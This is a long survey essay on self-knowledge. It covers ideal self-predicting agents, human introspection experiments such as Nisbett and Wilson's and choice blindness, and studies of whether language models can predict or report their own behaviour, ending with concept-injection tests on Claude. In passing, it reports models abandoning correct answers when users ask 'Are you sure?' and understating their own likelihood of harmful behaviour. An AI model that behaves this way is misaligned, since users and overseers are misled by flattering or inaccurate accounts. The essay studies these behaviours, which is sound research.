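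The agent takes the action with the highest value. Each choice is at least as good as what its self-model predicted, and the self-model then learns from that choice. Over time, the agent comes to predict that it will keep making such improvements. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* describes human planning as arguably similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

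Self-AIXI could start with the same error as the model in the three-card game. If its self-model predicts random play, opening with a diamond is worth 1/4 and opening with a heart is worth 1/2, so it opens with a heart. If it opened with a diamond, it would play two more diamonds and its self-model would improve. But as long as it opens with hearts, it gets no direct evidence of how it would play after a diamond, and has to infer this from its choices in other situations.

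Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, but their proof needs an assumption about such cases. Roughly, the agent must play almost as close to optimally after an unusual action as it does after the actions it normally takes. They conjecture that this holds except in exotic cases. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls the condition "slightly unnatural" and notes that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of strategies and environments. In small experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

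*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) shows that an ideal agent can also fail permanently in this way. The paper's agent, AIQI, learns the value of actions directly from past results. If those results come from a policy that AIQI can't control, it may end up choosing the actions that would be best if that policy made all the later choices. In some environments, AIQI then never learns to act well, although another policy could.

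Self-AIXI's proof also assumes that the agent's true policy is among those its self-model considers. This is hard to arrange, because adding the policy to the list changes the agent's predictions of itself, which can change its choices and therefore its policy. The list has to be a kind of fixed point, already containing the policy of the agent it produces. Meulemans and colleagues showed that the reflective oracles their ideal agents rely on, and a related device of their own, make such a list possible.

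Their own agents can also plan more than one step ahead before relying on the self-model. Suppose again that the self-model predicts random play in the three-card game. An agent that chooses one card and leaves the other two to its self-model values a diamond at 1/4. If it plans two cards, the value rises to 1/2, the same as for a heart, and if it plans all three, the value is 1. In longer problems, the self-model gradually learns to predict an agent that plans *k* steps ahead. Planning another *k* steps on top of that prediction is then like planning 2*k* steps, and repeating this process extends the planning further. Under some further assumptions, Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent eventually does as well as one that plans without limit.

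Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues combine them, so an agent can treat its own action as evidence about the world, including what a copy of itself will do. Ortega's rule forbids this inference.

Whether the inference is sound depends on what produced the action. Two copies run the same program, so one's choice is evidence about the other's. The imitating trader's purchase is a random guess and carries no information about the share, but the trader explains it as if the expert had made it. An agent that accurately understood how it makes its choices could use them as evidence without being misled.

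Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come to predict both themselves and the world accurately if they initially give some weight to the truth about both. The agent must also give every possible course of events some probability, so it is never certain that it won't take a particular action. This avoids the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem. But the theorem guarantees accurate predictions only along the course of events that actually happens. An agent that never takes the $10, or never opens with a diamond, could meet these conditions and still be wrong about what would have happened if it had.

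## Nisbett and Wilson's experiments on the reasons people give

People can be as wrong about why they just did something as about what they will do next week. In one experiment from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which pair was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone said no when asked whether it could have mattered, "usually with a worried glance at the interviewer". Differences in knit or weave seem a more sensible reason to prefer a pair of stockings than its place on the table.

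Nisbett and Wilson discovered by accident that an item's position affected people's choices, while trying to influence people with the smell of the clothes. The effect also appeared in a survey of 378 people who compared four different nightgowns. Shoppers may have habitually looked at everything before choosing, which would favour whatever they saw last.

### Influences that people miss or imagine

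In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Students who had learned that pair were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, learning the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected word from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. Some of them may have been right, since about half of those who gave the expected word would have done so without the cue.

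People also reported influences that weren't there. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86 per cent of those who read the description said it increased the impact.

People sometimes reversed cause and effect. Students watched one of two interviews with the same teacher, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, while most of those who saw the warm version found them attractive. The first group insisted that these features had made them dislike him, and denied that their dislike had affected their ratings of them.

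In an older experiment that Nisbett and Wilson review, the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier gave some people a useless hint before the real one by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped.

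Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes that produce their judgements and choices. People may notice both the cause and the result without being able to tell that one led to the other. But Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know a great deal about what they are attending to, feeling and planning, and that their explanations are often correct. For example, someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting him will give the right reason, because the blow was memorable and is an obvious reason to dislike anyone.

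The experiments don't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected mistakes. But most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect did influence people. Their own guesses about causes were no better than those of the people they studied.

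### Comparing people with observers

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly have caused it. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have just asked himself why people enjoy parties. Unlike an outsider, he can check that nobody he strongly dislikes was there, but that may be his only advantage. The National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge* (2011) defends the interpretive sensory-access theory, which extends this idea to knowledge of one's own thoughts. On that theory, people interpret themselves much as they interpret others, but with extra evidence such as inner speech and mental images.

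One test of special access is whether outsiders who know only the basic facts give the same explanation as the person who acted. If they do, that person's explanation is no evidence of special access, even if it is true.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the test with women who read a long job application for a post as a crisis counsellor. They varied five factors: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and would meet the reader. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each factor had affected each rating. Nisbett and Bellows measured a factor's actual effect by comparing the ratings of readers who were told about it with the ratings of those who weren't. Observers who never saw the application answered only questions such as how much they would like someone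 who was attractive.

| Rating | Correlation between readers' and observers' answers | Correlation between readers' answers and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three ratings, the readers' explanations were nearly unrelated to the actual effects, and the observers were about equally inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson propose counting people as aware of an influence only if they report it more accurately than such observers. Song and colleagues define introspection in AI using a similar comparison.

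Agreement with observers doesn't prove that people lack access to their own thought processes. The readers may have known directly what affected their ratings of intelligence, while the observers reached the same answers from general beliefs. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) makes a related objection, that treating similarity to observers as evidence of no access confounds the test. It also calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argues that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters wanted. Nisbett and Wilson had admitted that this was possible in some of their studies, and that people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

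Other critics said that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests, and that a reanalysis of the Nisbett and Bellows data showed clear evidence of access. Each correlation in the table rests on only five pairs of averages, and averages can hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant one point more and the other half one point less, and each reader reported the effect on her correctly. The average effect and the average report would both be zero. An observer who predicted no effect would match both averages, although every reader knew something about herself that the observer didn't.

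This criticism seems right, and it makes the Nisbett and Bellows result much less decisive than the correlations suggest. It weakens the stockings experiment less, because the position effect there was large and the stockings were identical, so there was no difference in quality for people to report.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

A later experiment could show that a particular person's reasons were false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

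People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including the swaps they identified only after the researchers explained the trick, they detected no more than 26 per cent. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. The researchers call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

In the other trials, people usually defended a choice they hadn't made. Some of their reasons could only have come from the face in front of them, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman gave dark hair as her reason. A few reasons fitted the original choice instead, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph. Raters who didn't know which faces had been swapped found the explanations of real and false choices equally confident, detailed and emotional. A listener therefore can't take a confident, detailed answer as a sign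 of a true one, though this doesn't show that people invent their reasons for real choices too.

People also overestimated their ability to notice the swaps. Among those who noticed none, 84 per cent said they would have noticed such a trick.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people, who detected 27.5 per cent of the swaps (*How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, 2006). Hall et al. found the same effect with jam and tea (*Magic at the Marketplace*, 2010). After shoppers chose a sample, the researchers secretly swapped it for the other one and had them taste or smell it again. The shoppers caught no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

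### Split-brain patients

Some patients with severe epilepsy have had an operation that cuts the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In most people, the left half controls speech. It also controls the right hand and processes what appears to the right of the point the person is looking at, while the right half controls the left hand and processes what appears to the left. After the operation, an experimenter can show something to the right half without the information reaching the half that controls speech.

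In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient known as P.S. They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, and asked him to pick matching pictures. His right hand picked a chicken and his left hand picked a shovel. When asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had information about the choice of the shovel but not about the snow, so he gave a reason that fitted the information it had.

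Here an observer who had seen both pictures would have explained the choice better than P.S. did. His case shows that someone can fluently explain an act without any access to its cause. But he was one person with an unusual brain, so his case doesn't show how often people with intact brains do this, and it gives no rate to compare with the 74 per cent or more of swaps that Johansson's participants missed.

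### Which reports are reliable

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, defend some self-reports by asking what the speaker could have remembered. In their model, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. Their reports are most reliable when they think aloud during a task or answer a specific question right after it. If asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer the answer.

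People could not have answered many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review from memory alone. One experimenter told people that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked them why, but the answer depends on what other people did. Questions about how someone would have reacted in different circumstances have the same problem. In other studies the experimenters waited too long to ask, or asked people to summarize many trials at once.

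People report their reasons much more accurately when they are consciously following a rule. In a card-sorting study that Ericsson and Simon cite, people gave reasons consistent with where they had put the card on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. Nisbett and Wilson would also expect this result, since they think people report explicit rules well.

Despite their different conclusions, both sides accept that people can report what they are attending to and the intermediate results of their thinking. Both can also explain why a shopper doesn't mention the position of the stockings. She never considered it, so she has no memory of it to report. Ericsson and Simon are right that this doesn't discredit everything else she says, but it does mean that an honest and complete account of her thoughts can omit what decided her choice. Asking promptly doesn't always produce an accurate account either. Another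 team later found substantial forgetting or invention in every task it tested when people described their thoughts afterwards.

### Guided questioning

Better questioning can greatly reduce choice blindness. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with faces on 30 students. After most swaps, the experimenter showed the student the wrong face and asked why they had chosen it. After one swap, the experimenter left the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes before they saw it again.

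The interviewer asked students to think back to the moment of choosing, then asked what they had looked at first, what happened next and how they knew they had decided. The interviewer never asked why they had made their choice, and didn't suggest any features of the faces. Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80 per cent) after an interview, and 16 of 48 (33 per cent) without one, although the long delay might have been expected to make the interviewed students do worse.

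The interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped and could have given unintended hints, although the researchers checked transcripts for suggestions about the faces. A bigger problem is that the students repeatedly pictured the face they had chosen during the interview, which would help them recognize a different one. This weakens Petitmengin and colleagues' inference that the students' descriptions of how they chose were also reliable, because someone can remember a face perfectly and still be wrong about what made it attractive, just as a shopper can remember which stockings she chose without knowing that their position influenced her. The interviews are therefore good evidence that people can recover more of a recent experience than they first report, but much weaker evidence that they can find its causes.

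### Doubts about present experience

Nisbett and Wilson allow that people know their current sensations. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people often misjudge even their current experience. One of his examples is peripheral vision. Many people think they see most of the scene in front of them clearly. If they stare straight ahead and slowly bring in a playing card from the side, they are surprised at how close to the centre it has to be before they can identify it.

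In *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013) defend introspection but accept that one person's report can be flawed if listeners take it as a complete and objective account of a mental process. They think critics and defenders disagree partly because they expect different things from introspection. Petitmengin and colleagues treat it as a skill people have to learn, so untrained people's mistakes needn't count against it.

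However, researchers can't easily check whether training makes reports of experience more accurate. They can measure how far position affects a choice, or whether someone can read a card at the edge of their vision, but they have no comparable measure of how clear the edge of the visual field *seems*. The observer comparison can't settle such cases because it needs an independent way to find out who is right.

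### The missing observers in research on language models

In August 2026, a review of posts on the forum LessWrong argued that researchers studying introspection in language models had neglected this literature. It reported that none of the experiments in the 22 posts it counted on the subject had compared a model with an outside observer or followed it across separate conversations. This criticism doesn't apply to the whole field, since other researchers have compared models' predictions about themselves with predictions by other models. The review also calls the question about human introspection settled, which overlooks most of the replies to Nisbett and Wilson.

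The review proposes two tests, neither of which its authors had run. In the first, a model whose memory lasts from one conversation to the next predicts what it will choose or refuse in later conversations. Outside observers make the same predictions from the model's past conversations, and they can see more of those conversations than the model can. The model must not see its predictions again, because it might make them come true. The result is the model's accuracy minus the observers'.

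This would test foresight, but Nisbett and Wilson tested explanations. A closer equivalent would be to vary something like the order of the options, ask the model why it chose as it did, and check whether it identified the influence better than an observer could.

The second test measures whether self-reports affect what a model does next. Researchers would record occasions when a model reports, for example, that its writing is becoming too formal and then corrects it. They would compare the model's later output with its output from similar periods without such a report. A difference wouldn't prove that the report caused the change, because whatever prompted the report could also have changed the writing. To test whether the report was the cause, the researchers would have to randomize when the model is allowed to report on itself.

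## Language models asked to predict their own answers

Comparing self-reports with an outside observer's judgements is much easier when the subject is a language model. Researchers can ask a model thousands of questions, start a fresh conversation each time so it has no record of its earlier answers, and use a second model as the observer. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced the experiment that most later work on the subject copies or disputes.

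Researchers asked models hypothetical questions about their own answers. For example, a model read the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and had to predict the second character of its own continuation. To check the prediction, the researchers gave the same model the unfinished sentence in a separate conversation. If it wrote "Fuji", the right prediction was "u". In other questions, the model had to predict whether it would answer with an even number, or whether it would pick the option that makes more money. The questions were about a property of the answer because a model asked for the whole answer could have ignored the words "suppose you were asked" and responded to the rest. The models couldn't write out any reasoning first.

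Without extra training, models predicted their own answers about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. For example, a model trained to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions was tested on predicting the second character of the next animal it would name in a list. Training raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

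Researchers trained a language model on examples of its own behaviour, then trained a second model on the same examples. They asked both models to predict the first model's answers to new prompts.

| Model whose answers they predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o had the same evidence about Llama as Llama did, and was generally the more capable model. If both had relied only on that evidence, GPT-4o should have predicted Llama's answers at least as well as Llama did. Llama did better, so it must have used something GPT-4o lacked, and the obvious candidate is its own weights and activations. Binder and colleagues therefore took the result as evidence of privileged access. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

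The trained models could also predict something about the answers they were less likely to give. If a model asked for an animal outputs "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, it should predict "a" as the second character 70 per cent of the time. The training examples contained only each prompt's most likely answer, yet training Llama on its own behaviour cut its average error on such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points. The other model trained on Llama's behaviour still had an error of 21.3 points.

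In another test, the researchers changed a model's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any hypothetical questions. This also changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent. If it had only memorized facts about its earlier behaviour, its predictions should have matched the old answers more often than the new ones.

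### What else could produce the advantage

Llama and GPT-4o each predicted its own answers better than the other model could, which can't be explained by one model being a worse learner. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples, so the gap wasn't due to too few examples. The models also kept their advantage when Binder and colleagues adjusted the test prompts to allow for the possibility that fine-tuning had made the models' answers more repetitive and so easier to guess.

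"Looking Inward" suggests that the model most likely runs the task internally. A neural network processes text in layers, each working on the output of the one before. If a model is asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Mount", its earlier layers might work out that the word is "Fuji" and its later layers might pick out the "u". GPT-4o can't do this for Llama because it has different associations with "Mount", and 30,000 examples can't teach it all of Llama's.

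Silent simulation meets Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection, which requires a model to report a fact that a stronger model with the same training data couldn't. It is harder to reconcile with Song and colleagues' stricter definition, which compares the model with any outsider who uses no more computation. An outsider who can send Llama the unfinished sentence will learn the second character with about the same amount of computation. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment as evidence of privileged self-access.

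*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, because each has access to the concepts it has learned, but denies that this shows any awareness of their own processing. That seems right, since a person asked for the second letter of the animal they would name can think of an animal and report the letter without knowing how the animal came to mind.

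### Where the advantage vanished

If models do run the task silently, they should struggle when the answer is too long to work out before they start writing, and they did. Even after training, they did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting whether a film review they wrote would be favourable, what they would name the main character of a story, or how long a response would be.

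The advantage also disappeared on a task the models could learn. Chatbots often abandon a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?", and Binder and colleagues trained models to predict when this would happen. Llama predicted when it would change its own answers with 74.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, scored 76.5 per cent. Llama's answer changes evidently follow patterns that another model can learn from examples.

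Training models to predict their own answers also didn't improve their self-knowledge in general. On a broad test of what models know about themselves and their situation, GPT-4o scored 0.48 after this training and 0.49 after comparable training without self-prediction. It improved only at predicting its own next tokens, a task that closely resembled the training.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used the same two-model design to test whether a model can tell what caused its behaviour. In one example, the model Gemma misreads a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers rename the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They collected many such edits and trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict which ones would change a model's behaviour. Training improved the predictions, but neither model predicted its own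 behaviour better than the other model could predict it after training on the same data.

These models are much smaller than GPT-4o or Llama 70B, so their size might explain the result. But the task is also hard to do without writing anything out, because the model would have to work out its response to both versions of the prompt and compare them. The "Are you sure?" result shows that a change of task can remove the advantage even in the larger models.

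### Judgements about grammar

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested for introspection in models not trained to predict themselves. They also raised a problem with Binder and colleagues' comparison. Similar models predict each other better, and every model resembles itself most, so even without special access to its own workings, a model could predict itself better than other models can.

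They tested 21 open models, with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights. Some were near-twins that differed only in the random numbers from which their training began. The researchers could measure what each model "knew" about a pair of sentences directly, since a language model assigns a probability to any string of words. For a grammatical sentence S₁ and an ungrammatical S₂ that differs from it only slightly, the model's direct preference is

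log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

The researchers also asked each model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. They calculated how well each model's stated preferences matched its own direct preferences and those of every other model. A model with privileged access should match itself better than it matches even a nearly identical model.

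On the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model's stated preferences matched its own direct preferences slightly better than those of unrelated models, but no better than those of nearly identical models or others in the same family. After the researchers adjusted for similarity between models, a model's match with itself was, if anything, weaker than expected. The models understood the questions, since they usually identified the grammatical sentence by either method.

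In a second experiment, models judged which of two words better continued a text. The texts were encyclopedia articles, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The experiment again found no special match between a model's judgements and its own probabilities.

The comparison with nearly identical models improves on Binder and colleagues' design. However, the questions were about English rather than about the model. Someone can say "whom" is correct and never use it without being wrong about themselves. The experiment is good evidence that a model doesn't judge grammar simply by reading off the probabilities it uses to write, but weaker evidence that it couldn't report those probabilities if asked or trained to.

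### Guessing the temperature

Sampling temperature controls the randomness of a model's output. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini directly for its temperature, it usually answered that it didn't have one. But after writing a short sentence about elephants, it correctly classified the setting as high or low.

Song and colleagues repeated this with two GPT and two Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. They varied the type of sentence they asked for (factual, "crazy" or unspecified) and its subject (elephants, unicorns or murlocs, which are creatures from a video game). Whatever the real temperature, all four models nearly always reported a high one after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, because they were judging how strange the sentence was.

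The researchers also showed the other models the sentences and the request that had produced them. No model judged its own temperature more accurately than an outside model did, and neither kind of judgment was better than chance.

This result is compatible with Binder and colleagues'. The software applies the temperature after the network has calculated its probabilities, so the network's only evidence of the temperature is the sampled text, which an outsider can also read. Even a model that was good at reporting its activations would probably have no privileged access to the temperature.

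### Introspect-Bench

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report that untrained models do have privileged access to their own policy, meaning the way they turn inputs into outputs. Their test, Introspect-Bench, has four parts:

- The model predicts a particular word of the answer it would give to a question.
- It predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it would take after reasoning at length.
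- It reads a text it has written and identifies which of several similar prompts produced it.
- It writes clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model guesses the word.

One study compared about ten models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 Fast, and had each model attempt the tasks for the others as well as for itself. On average, models did better on themselves, and a margin this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. The clue-writing task contributed little to the margin because every model scored above 90 per cent on it.

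The comparison is less strict than Binder and colleagues', because their observers were trained on 30,000 examples of the first model's behaviour and these were given none. A model that must predict the third word of Llama's answer, with no information about how Llama writes, can do little better than give its own third word. This works best when the model is predicting itself, so the whole advantage of self-prediction could come from similarity between the predictor and the model it predicts. The grammar study controlled for this similarity, but Naphade and colleagues didn't.

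The researchers had GPT 5.2 reason through each of the 196 ethical dilemmas and recorded how likely it was to choose each option. They then asked it, without letting it reason, either to choose immediately or to predict what it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were much closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were, so it could partly foresee where its reasoning would lead. However, they didn't test whether another model could predict GPT 5.2's choices equally well.

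The researchers found, in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, a possible cause of the difference between predicted and immediate answers. When they asked for a prediction, one late layer of the network drew on the text of the dilemma more evenly instead of concentrating on a few words. Copying this pattern into the run that produced an immediate answer accounted for 23.9 per cent of the difference. They conjecture that the pattern makes the model consider the dilemma more broadly. If so, asking for a prediction may make the model think harder about the dilemma without making it examine itself.

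*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found that models had an advantage without special training, in this case at explaining their own answers. It measured how much an explanation of a model's answer helped a separate model predict the first one's behaviour. Models' explanations of their own answers helped more than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. Some models may have benefited from seeing their own private reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any. The outside explainers again came from different families, so the comparison doesn't show how well a nearly identical model would have done.

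### Predicting habits

People who ask a model about itself usually want to know how it tends to behave, such as whether it would lie under pressure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether 12 models could predict such behaviour, using nine sets of behavioural tests. In one set, they measured how often each model abandoned a correct answer when challenged, for each exam subject. They then asked the model to predict those rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual rates.

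| What they used to predict a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its own prediction, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own prediction, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction for "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |

Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's predictions with every model's behaviour. The predictions correlated about as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with the model's own (0.27), so a model's description of itself was no more useful than its description of AI in general. Similar behaviour across models doesn't explain this result, because in some tests, such as those of whether a model follows company policy while serving customers, most of the measurable variation was specific to the individual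 model.

Giving a model its own test results raised the correlation to 0.19, but a different model given the same results reached 0.28. Observers also did at least as well as subjects in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment on judging job applicants. Asking models about "you" rather than about AI agents in general did lower their predicted rates of harmful behaviour, by about 15 percentage points.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models learned to predict the habits in those records, but the training changed those habits, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before training. More examples of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem, because a correct prediction must remain true after the model has learned it, making it a fixed point.

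### Looking for a shared cause inside the model

None of these experiments directly tests whether a self-report depends on the state it describes. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tried to test this by giving a model preferences that they knew exactly. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each of whom had a random weight for each feature of the options. Gregor Samsa, for example, chose between washing machines that differed in five features, including noise and price. The model saw the options and the right choices, but not the weights.

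In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature. Early in training, its choices already followed the hidden weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights its choices implied. Later in training, those correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to describe its preferences accurately, although nobody had trained it to do so. It couldn't have guessed them from common sense, because they were random.

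Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well, but not to report their preferences accurately. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference in a layer early enough for the parts that produce language to use. They removed the effects of training layer by layer and found that the accurate version of Qwen3-32B relied on layers five or six places earlier than the inaccurate version did. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller model that had failed to report its preferences, its reports became much more accurate.

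Finally, the researchers made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same character's preferences and made choices that matched them well, but only one reported them accurately. The researchers estimated how much each newly trained part of a model contributed to its choices and to its reports, then scored the similarity of the two patterns, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated. The average score was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others, which suggests that the accurate models used more of the same parts for both tasks.

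The scores of the two groups overlap, so the method can't yet show whether a particular model's report is trustworthy. All the accurate models were also built on the later version of Qwen3-32B and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so the difference might partly reflect longer training. Even so, the difference and the layer experiments together are the best evidence here that a model's report can come from the same source as the behaviour it describes, which would satisfy Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection. An outsider could work out the weights from the model's choices, as the researchers did, so this evidence doesn't establish privileged access.

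### Why the experiments disagree

Differences in what models had to predict explain much of the conflict. Binder and colleagues found that models had an advantage in predicting their short answers, which a network can compute while it reads the question, but not in predicting whether they would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?". Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is because the second letter of an answer can be present in the activations for a single prompt, whereas a habit shows only across many prompts, and the network may never represent how often it does something. Unfortunately, models have shown the clearest advantage on questions that anyone with access to the model could answer by running it.

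Fine-tuning explains some of the remaining difference between the studies' results. Binder and colleagues' models could barely predict themselves before fine-tuning, so it isn't surprising that the models in the grammar study, which weren't fine-tuned, showed no advantage. But fine-tuning isn't enough by itself, since Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned their models and found no advantage.

How well self-prediction compares also depends on the observer. Introspect-Bench used untrained observers from other model families, which are easy to beat. A nearly identical model is much harder to beat, and so is the average behaviour of other models. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, that average had a correlation of 0.53 with a model's actual behaviour, more than twice that of the model's own best predictions.

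Model size doesn't explain the negative results. The grammar study included a model with 405 billion weights, several times as many as Llama 70B, and Blandfort and Pawar found no clear improvement in Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. Small models may be unable to predict their own answers at all, as GPT-3.5's results suggest, but larger models don't necessarily predict theirs better than an outsider can.

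Similarity could still explain Binder and colleagues' main result, because GPT-4o and Llama are very different models. One could test this by training a model very similar to Llama on Llama's behaviour, then comparing how well each predicts Llama's answers on only the prompts that the two models answer differently. If Llama still did better, similarity alone couldn't be the reason, though Llama might just be silently answering the question.

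## Experiments that plant a concept inside a language model

A model can predict its own answer by silently working it out, so a correct prediction doesn't show that it can observe what is happening inside it. In a more direct test, called concept injection, researchers put a known pattern into a model's activations and ask the model what it notices. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the experiment in 2025 in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

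### How researchers inject a concept

At each layer of a language model, the activations form a long list of numbers, called a vector. To find the vector for "bread", Lindsey gave a model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations at one layer just before it answered. He then subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words:

*v* = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words.

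The average contains whatever all such requests have in common, so the difference should mostly represent bread.

In a new conversation, the model reads that a researcher can inject thoughts into it and will do so on some trials. The researcher asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, software adds the vector at one layer while the model reads the question and writes its answer:

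new activations = original activations + *αv*.

The number *α* sets the strength of the injection. On ordinary trials, the software adds nothing.

The detection rate is the share of injection trials on which the model reports noticing a thought. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary trials on which the model reports the same thing, because a model that always answered "yes" would have a detection rate of 100%. Whether the model names the right concept has to be scored separately. Adding the "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write "bread" in answer to any question, so it could name the concept without having noticed anything unusual.

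In an ordinary conversation, nobody can check a model's claim that it is thinking about bread, and the model could have learned to make such claims from human writing. In an injection experiment, the researcher knows whether a concept was injected. Someone who sees only the text before the model's answer can't tell, because that text is the same either way. The researcher is less certain which concept was injected, since, as Lindsey acknowledges, a vector may represent something to the model besides the intended word.

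### What Claude noticed

Lindsey tested nine versions of Anthropic's model Claude with 50 words. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. The order matters because once the concept is in the answer, a model could notice it by reading its own text, as any reader could. In one trial, Claude denied detecting anything, wrote the injected word "amphitheaters" in the middle of its next sentence, and then retracted the denial.

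The two most capable models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. The released models raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary trials.

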